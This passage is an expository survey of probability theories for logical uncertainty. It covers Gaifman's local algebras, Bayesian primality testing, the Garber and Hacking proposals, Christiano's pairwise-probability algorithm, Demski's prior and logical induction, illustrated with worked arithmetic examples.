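If S contains "2^67 − 1 is prime" and the axioms of arithmetic, but not the intermediate steps connecting them, the sentence can have any probability. If S also contains every line of Cole's multiplication and of the derivation from it to "2^67 − 1 is composite", the probability of "2^67 − 1 is prime" must be 0.

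A program can check these conditions. It starts with the axioms in S, adds every sentence of S that follows from them by one application of a rule, and repeats until no new sentences appear, which takes at most as many rounds as S has sentences. The same search from a premise α finds everything that α locally implies. The conditions then become a finite list of linear equations and inequalities. A prior over S can be computable and also give arithmetic a positive probability, which no coherent prior over all sentences can do.

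### Closing the set under "and", "or" and "not"

In the first version, S may contain α and β without containing "α and β", which leaves the conditional probability of α given β undefined. Gaifman's second version closes the set under the three connectives. The closed set is infinite, but its n basic sentences again give only 2^n cells, and every compound sentence corresponds to a set of them. Local proofs rule out the cells they contradict, and the result is a local algebra. A probability is then any set of weights on the remaining cells that adds up to 1.

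For example, let p be "2^67 − 1 is prime" and let f be "193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 2^67 − 1". Take a reader who has seen Cole's two factors but has not multiplied them. A local proof leads from f to not-p, which strikes out the cell where both are true. The reader might weight the other three like this:

| Cell | Before multiplying | After |
|---|---|---|
| p, not f | 0.3 | struck out |
| not p, f | 0.6 | 1 |
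| not p, not f | 0.1 | struck out |

At first p has probability 0.3. Once the reader does the multiplication, the set includes its lines, so f has a local proof and the probability of p drops to 0.

The same two things can happen whenever the set grows. New basic sentences split the old cells into smaller ones, and the reasoner can divide the old weights among the parts. New local proofs rule out cells, and if any of those had positive weight, no probability on the larger algebra agrees with the old one, so the reasoner has to revise. The natural way to revise is to condition on the newly proved sentences, which gives the last column of the table. Conditioning fails only if the reasoner had put no weight on the surviving cells.

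Because of the closure, the reasoner must be certain of every tautology built from the basic sentences. With 300 basic sentences, it must also keep track of about 10^90 cells.

### How sure ten tests make us

Gaifman's main example is the randomised primality test associated with Michael Rabin. To test an odd number n, one writes n − 1 as 2^s × d with d odd, picks a random a between 1 and n − 1, and computes the remainders of a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on, up to a^(2^(s−1)d), on division by n. The number passes if the first remainder is 1 or if any of them is n − 1. A prime passes for every a, while a composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible values. For example, the composite number 2^67 − 1 passes when a = 2, but it passes for fewer than one in 10^14 of the possible values.

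Suppose a number has prior probability π of being prime and passes k independent tests. By Bayes's theorem,

Pr(prime | k passes) ≥ π / (π + (1 − π) × 4^−k).

With π = 1/1000 and k = 10, the odds that the number is composite are at most 999/4^10, or about 0.00095. This is just under 2^−10, so the number is prime with probability above 1 − 2^−10. A higher prior raises this probability. With fifty tests, the odds are at most 999/2^100, and the probability that the number is prime exceeds 1 − 2^−90.

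The probability that a number is composite after passing ten tests depends on the prior. It can be much larger than 4^−10, about one in a million, which bounds the probability that a composite number passes all ten. If only one number in a billion were prime, and composites passed as often as the bound allows, composites would outnumber primes by about 950 to 1 among the numbers that passed. But near 2^400 about one number in 277 is prime, so a prior of 1/1000 is cautious.

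All of this is ordinary probability as long as someone draws the number at random. But 2^400 − 593 is a fixed number, and it is prime, so a reasoner who is certain of all arithmetical truths gives the sentence "2^400 − 593 is prime" probability 1 before running any test.

A local algebra makes this calculation possible. Let S contain the sentence "2^400 − 593 is prime", sentences that report the test outcomes, and the general facts about how common primes are and how often composites pass, but none of the divisions that would show whether the number is prime. Then no local proof distinguishes it from a typical number of its size, and the reasoner may give it the same prior. The factor of 1/4 still applies, because it comes from the random choice of a. S must also leave out quicker proofs. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a fairly short proof that it is prime, and current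 software finds one for a number of this size almost at once.

The conclusion is still only as good as the prior. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) models fair bets on unproven mathematical statements. He makes a related point about Doron Zeilberger's proposed "semi-rigorous proofs", which he thinks would be inherently subjective.

### Other ways to give up omniscience

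Hacking had already weakened the usual theory in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He allows someone to be sure of α and of "α implies β" without being sure of β, because the person may never have put the two together. This is realistic, but it exposes the person to a sure loss. If "α implies β" means "not α, or β", and the person gives β probability 0.6, a bookmaker can sell them one-dollar bets on α and on "α implies β" for a dollar each, and buy a one-dollar bet on β from them for 60 cents. The bookmaker collects $1.40 and pays out at most a dollar on balance, whichever of α and β are true, so the person loses at least 40 cents. Hacking can reply that the person doesn't see the loss coming. Gaifman's reasoner avoids the loss if S contains all three sentences. If the reasoner is sure of the first two, β must also have probability 1, because it follows from them in one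 step. The reasoner can miss a consequence only when some sentence needed to prove it lies outside S.

Garber wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. In 1915 Einstein argued for his field equations from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The evidence e already had probability 1, so conditioning on it could not raise the probability of the theory h. What raised it, according to Garber, was the discovery that h entails e. He therefore adds "A implies B" to the language as a new atomic sentence with no internal structure, and ties it to its meaning by one condition:

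Pr(A and B and "A implies B") = Pr(A and "A implies B").

This keeps modus ponens, which Hacking gives up. Garber proves that a coherent prior can satisfy the condition and still give almost all of these new sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. In his example, h and "h implies e" each have probability 0.4 and their conjunction has probability 0.3, so learning the implication raises the probability of h to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach of this type solves the problem of old evidence, but his argument does not refute the coherence result.

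Garber describes his framework as a hand-held calculator for one problem at a time, which makes it similar to Gaifman's finite set. Garber's agent, too, must know every tautology of the language. But the new sentence is atomic, so someone halfway through a proof that 2^67 − 1 is composite can't use the partial proof in Garber's framework until it is finished. With local proofs, each line can affect the probabilities of the others as soon as it is in the set. That seems to me an advantage for reasoning about arithmetic, though not necessarily for Garber's own problem.

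Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane approach mathematical uncertainty through Bruno de Finetti's notion of coherence in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012). De Finetti asks people to state prices for whichever bets they choose, and calls the prices coherent if no finite combination of the bets loses money in every possible case. As in Gaifman's first version, nobody has to price every compound of the sentences they bet on. Whether the prices are coherent depends on which cases count as possible. If 2^67 − 1 is composite in all of them, anyone who pays 30 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is prime is sure to lose the 30 cents. De Finetti's rule therefore allows people to have no opinion on some sentences, but it does not allow mistakes about the arithmetical sentences they do price. Gaifman's local algebras allow such mistakes, because a case counts as possible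 until a local proof rules it out.

### The choice of set

Gaifman's reasoner is still logically omniscient within S. If S contains 100,000 sentences that can be arranged into a proof of α, then α must have probability 1, even if nobody has noticed the arrangement. This is tolerable for a machine, since the search described above will find the proof, but for a person the problem of logical omniscience remains, though only within S.

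The theory also doesn't determine which set to use. The sentences a person has thought about are an obvious candidate, but people keep thinking of new ones, and adding one sentence can move a probability from 0.3 to 0. Gaifman accepts that subjective probabilities shift with context. This is plausible as a description of people, but it means that two reasoners can disagree about "2^67 − 1 is prime" without either breaking a rule.

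Local algebras handle learning better than the 1982 framework, in which checking cases could never change the probability of an arithmetical law. Let g be "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", and suppose S contains some instances of g and local proofs that g implies them. If g has probability 0.2 and the conjunction of the instances has probability 0.4, then verifying them raises the probability of g to 0.5. But nothing forces the probability further towards 1, because the Gaifman condition concerns infinitely many instances and S has only finitely many basic sentences.

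The conditions also rule out some assignments without choosing among the rest. They permit a prior of 1/277 for "2^400 − 593 is prime", but also one of 10^−100, under which passing fifty primality tests would give almost no assurance that the number is prime. The prior of 1/277 comes from treating the number as typical of its size, an assumption the theory does not supply. Christiano's 2014 algorithm was an attempt to have a program choose the probabilities. A later algorithm by Garrabrant and colleagues assigns a probability to every sentence, and often learns to predict a pattern of truths well before it could check them.

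## Christiano's algorithm and the problem of learning from patterns

In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Paul Christiano's *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) reproduces the abstract. Christiano proposes a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updates those probabilities on observations. He writes that the main difficulty is to relax the requirement of logical consistency enough for a reasoner with limited resources to meet it, while still letting the reasoner make useful inferences and learn correctly from evidence.

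He starts from a compact definition of coherence, which *The two update problem part 1* restates. Tautologies have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and for any φ and ψ,

Pr(φ) = Pr(φ ∧ ψ) + Pr(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

Christiano proves that these three rules hold exactly when the probabilities come from a distribution over worlds. A reasoner with finite memory can apply them only to the sentences it keeps track of. In a note on work he did with Christiano and others at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Hahn gives a version of the rules for a finite set S of sentences. The equation has to hold only when all three of its sentences are in S, and two equivalent sentences need equal probabilities only if some proof of their equivalence uses only sentences in S. This version resembles Gaifman's use of local proofs but is weaker. For example, if S contains a and "a and b" but not "a and not-b",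 Hahn's rules allow "a and b" to be more probable than a.

### Storing probabilities in pairs

Full coherence over even a few hundred sentences takes a lot of computation because there are so many cells to track. In Section 2.4 of his work, Christiano explores a less demanding representation, which *A tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning for pairwise specified probability distributions* discusses in detail. The reasoner stores the probability of each sentence and, for each pair, the probability that both are true. For 300 sentences, that takes 45,150 numbers. The collection can grow and shrink as the reasoner explores.

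Pairs do not capture everything. Let x and y be two long numbers whose last digits nobody has looked at, and consider three sentences:

- a: x is odd
- b: y is odd
- c: x + y is odd

Sentences a, b and c each have probability 1/2, and each pair is true together with probability 1/4. They can't all be true, but the stored numbers would be the same for three tosses of a fair coin, which can all land heads. A reasoner that learns a and b therefore can't conclude from its table that c is false. It can if it also tracks a fourth sentence, d, "x and y are both odd", with Pr(d) = 1/4 and Pr(c ∧ d) = 0. Learning a and b then makes d certain, and d rules out c.

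Some consistency checks remain cheap. Write the stored numbers as a square table, or matrix, with Pr(φᵢ ∧ φⱼ) in row i and column j. If they come from a real distribution over worlds, then for any weights w₁, …, wₙ,

Σ wᵢ wⱼ Pr(φᵢ ∧ φⱼ) ≥ 0,

because the left side is the average of a square, namely the square of the total weight of the true sentences. Mathematicians call such a matrix positive semidefinite, and a program can test for this property quickly. But some incoherent tables pass. Suppose three sentences each have probability 0.5 and each pair has probability 0.15. The matrix is positive semidefinite, even with a tautology added to the list, yet the probability that at least one of the three is true would have to be at least 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05. Itamar Pitowsky showed in 1991 that deciding whether a table of pairs is truly coherent is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely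 to exist.

The table is harder to update than to store. When the reasoner learns φ₁, the usual rule gives φ₂ the new probability Pr(φ₁ ∧ φ₂)/Pr(φ₁), and the table holds both numbers. But the new probability of φ₂ ∧ φ₃ depends on the probability that all three sentences are true, which the table doesn't record. Christiano therefore treats the table as the covariance matrix of a many-dimensional normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero. The relative entropy between two such distributions has an explicit formula, so the program can use it to look for the distribution closest to the old one among those that give φ₁ probability 1.

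The drawback is that the updated probability of φ₂ need not equal the usual ratio, even after a single observation. The post on pairwise distributions proposes a variant that uses the sentences' own probabilities as the means. This restores the ratio for one observation but can produce a negative probability after two. Suppose three sentences each have probability 1/3, and any two of them have probability 0.01 of both being true. The bell curve then has nearly all its weight where the three truth values add up to about 1. If the reasoner learns that two of the sentences are true, the third value must be negative to keep the sum near 1, and that sentence's "probability" comes out at −0.78.

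### Starting probabilities

The table also needs numbers to begin with. Hahn credits Christiano with the idea of choosing the coherent probabilities that maximise an entropy-like quantity, for example

−Σ μ(φ) P(φ) log P(φ), with μ(φ) = 2^−length(φ).

Hahn's note leaves out the minus sign, without which the formula would favour extreme probabilities. If a sentence and its negation have the same weight, their joint contribution is largest when both have probability 1/2. So the formula keeps the probability of every sentence as close to 1/2 as coherence permits, giving priority to short sentences.

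Hahn calls this version naive, and a small example supports this. Let S contain a, b, "a and b" and their negations. The formula gives all three sentences probability 1/2, which requires a and b to be either both true or both false. Learning a would then make the reasoner certain of b, although logic doesn't connect them. If S also contains "a and not-b", "b and not-a" and "neither", and all four combinations have equal weight, each gets probability 1/4 and the spurious connection disappears. As with Demski's grammar, the result depends on which sentences the reasoner includes.

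### Mathematics as hidden structure

Christiano also applies his framework to the question of how people come to know mathematics. He treats a mathematical theory as latent structure that constrains physical observations. We don't observe latent structure directly, but it explains patterns in what we do observe, as a disease explains symptoms. If arithmetic explains how calculators, abacuses and piles of stones behave, then their behavior is evidence about arithmetic.

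The reader from the earlier example has seen Cole's two factors of 2^67 − 1 but hasn't multiplied them, and gives probability 0.6 to the claim that their product is 2^67 − 1 and 0.3 to "2^67 − 1 is prime". A calculator then multiplies the factors and displays 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which is 2^67 − 1. If it would display this number with probability 0.99 when the claim is right and 0.01 when it is wrong, the display had probability 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. The probability of "2^67 − 1 is prime" therefore falls from 0.3 to (0.3 × 0.01)/0.598, or about 0.005.

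The same reasoning can support a whole theory. Suppose a theory starts with probability 1/1000 and predicts the answers to ten yes-or-no calculations, each with 99 per cent reliability. Without the theory, yes and no are equally likely each time. If all ten predictions succeed, the theory's probability rises to about 0.48. This account fits how people learn arithmetic as children, and it allows evidence to change the probability of the axioms. It applies only if the reasoner hasn't already settled the calculations by proof.

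Christiano saw a difficulty in that requirement, which he called the paradox of ignorance. *The two update problem part 1* sets out his scenario. Two agents want to know whether every number has a property F. Every number does, but their axioms don't prove it. Both can query a machine that checks whether a given number has F and takes longer for larger numbers. One agent has much more computing power than the other.

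Suppose each agent starts with probability 1/2 for the law and, if the law is false, expects the cases to behave like tosses of a fair coin. The weaker agent asks the machine about the first ten numbers, and the answers raise its probability for the law to 1024/1025. The stronger agent has already proved those ten cases. If it set the probability of each case to 1 but left the law at 1/2, it learns nothing from the machine's first ten answers and must wait for slow answers about larger numbers, so its extra computing power has made it learn more slowly.

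Christiano considers one possible solution, which is to let a proof of an instance raise the law's probability as much as observing that instance would. According to the post, this is harder than it sounds, because updating on a proof worked differently from conditioning on a sentence in every prior that its author and Scott Garrabrant considered.

*Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* argues that there is no paradox, because the stronger agent may know other reasons why the small cases hold, which leave less for the law to explain. That is right if the reasons apply only to small numbers. But in Christiano's scenario the stronger agent has only computed the cases, and a computation gives no separate explanation of why they all came out the same way. A commenter on that post also points out that as unrelated explanations accumulate, they start to look like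 a coincidence, which ought to make the law more probable. The objection therefore doesn't remove the problem for the agents that Christiano describes. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* presents a later prior with a property that is meant to avoid it.

### The 90 per cent test

A universal law implies each of its instances, but a statistical law bears on them less directly, and participants in the 2013 workshop found that Demski's prior does not handle statistical laws correctly. Suppose a reasoner knows only that exactly 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10^100 have F. Let n be the last hundred digits of the whole-number part of 7^7^7^7 × π, which nobody can compute. Unless there is a logical reason to do otherwise, the reasoner should give F(n) a probability of about 0.9. This is one of four properties that Hahn thinks a good prior should have. The others are that a program can compute and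 update it quickly, that it converges as S grows, regardless of the order in which sentences are added, and that it gives every sentence of length ℓ that could be true a probability of at least 2^−ℓ.

Demski's prior has the last two of these, but gives F(n) about 0.5. Hahn's explanation follows the process that builds a random theory. With the 90 per cent statement in place, the process still chooses between F(k) and not-F(k) by a fair coin for each k it reaches. After about 2 × 10^99 numbers, half of them have failed to have F, which uses up all the permitted exceptions, and every remaining number must have F. If the process reached the numbers in a random order, each would have a one-fifth chance of being among the coin tosses, and the probability would be

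0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9.

But the process tends to draw short sentences first. Most numbers below 10^100 take about a hundred digits to write, whereas n can be described in a few symbols, so a coin toss almost certainly decides F(n). The reasoner therefore expects half of all numbers with short descriptions to be exceptions to a rule that only a tenth of numbers break, even when the descriptions have nothing to do with F.

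This calculation may be open to objection because Hahn puts the 90 per cent statement into the theory at the start, whereas conditioning means running the process without assuming it and keeping the runs in which it comes out true. If the process only tossed a coin for each number, conditioning would treat all numbers alike and give each a probability of 0.9.

The objection is correct about coin tosses, but Demski's process also draws general statements. The chance that 10^100 fair tosses contain exactly 90 per cent heads is about 2^−(0.53 × 10^100). The process is vastly more likely to draw the 90 per cent statement itself near the start, because the statement is short. So in nearly all the runs that survive conditioning, this statement, or something that implies it, joined the theory early. Many of these runs then go as Hahn describes, but in others the process also draws a simple rule,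 such as "F fails exactly for the multiples of 10", before it reaches F(n). The value 0.5 is therefore only a rough estimate, though the process is biased towards it.

Christiano's entropy formula has the same bias when applied directly. Suppose exactly nine of ten sentences are true, and the first is three symbols shorter than the others, so that its weight is eight times theirs. Maximising the formula under this constraint gives P/(1 − P) = e^(λ/μ) for each sentence, where μ is the sentence's weight and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 9. A sentence with a larger weight therefore gets a probability closer to 1/2.

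| Method | 1st sentence | 2nd | 3rd | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss ten fair coins, then condition on nine being true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Assume nine are true, then settle the sentences in order by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.998 |
| Assume nine are true, then maximise the entropy formula | 0.583 | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.935 |

This result applies to the formula from the workshop. It doesn't necessarily apply to the 2014 algorithm, which instead updates by minimising relative entropy.

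Hahn thought that the most promising repair was to change the evidence. Instead of "90 per cent of the numbers have F", the reasoner would learn that a number chosen at random, with short sentences favoured according to μ, has F with probability 0.9. In the ten-sentence example, the weights in the evidence cancel the weights in the formula, so every sentence gets the desired probability of 0.9. But μ depends on the length of sentences, which the language cannot express. Hahn suggested adding symbols for it and extending the rules of coherence to match, but didn't carry this out.

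### Sampling programs instead of sentences

The problem stayed open for some time after Christiano's work. In an abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty.

One line of work modified Demski's prior to draw random Turing machines, each of which prints a finite or infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the theory so far, the process adds all of it to the theory at once. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the main gain is that some infinite computable lists now have positive probability. For example, Peano arithmetic adds infinitely many induction axioms to Q, but a short program can print them all, so the whole theory can be added in one draw.

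*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proves that this prior is uniformly coherent, which means that its computable approximations learn certain logical relations across a sequence of sentences. For example, each number on a list of hard-to-compute numbers has a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 on division by 3, so exactly one of the three sentences stating these remainders is true. A short program can print this fact for every number, and the fact joins the theory long before anyone computes the remainders. As the approximation proceeds along the list, the three probabilities for each new number therefore add to nearly 1.

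The probabilities could still be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 when the remainders are in fact evenly spread, because uniform coherence constrains only how probabilities relate to one another. The 90 per cent test checks whether they match frequencies. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that its researchers could achieve two such properties separately but found it difficult to get both at once. Sampling programs also doesn't remove the difference between assuming a statement and conditioning on it, as *The two update problem part 3* acknowledges. The approximation is also far from practical, since at its fifth stage it allows 2^65,536 steps for each consistency check.

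### Logical induction

Logical induction gets both properties by giving up a fixed prior. Its probabilities are the share prices mentioned earlier, which change daily as a slow theorem-prover settles more sentences. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) require that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Consider the sentences "the digit of π in position 10^k is not 7", for k = 1, 2, 3, .... Suppose 90 per cent are true and no efficient strategy can pick out the exceptions. If the prices stayed near 50 cents, a trader could keep buying and make about 40 cents per share on average. The prices must therefore approach 90 cents, well before the theorem-prover reaches the digits in question. A similar argument shows that the prices of related sentences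 must fit together, and in the limit they form a coherent prior.

All of this holds only in the long run. The prices would still meet the criterion if those for the first million days were arbitrary, so the criterion guarantees nothing about the price of "2^67 − 1 is prime" on any particular day before the theorem-prover refutes it. It also gives no useful bound on how long the prices take to become good. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* describes the algorithm as computable, but it is far too slow to run in practice. The limit on learning universal laws that holds for Demski's prior also applies to these prices. If a law is true but the theorem-prover can never prove it, as with Gödel's sentence G, its price converges to less than a dollar.
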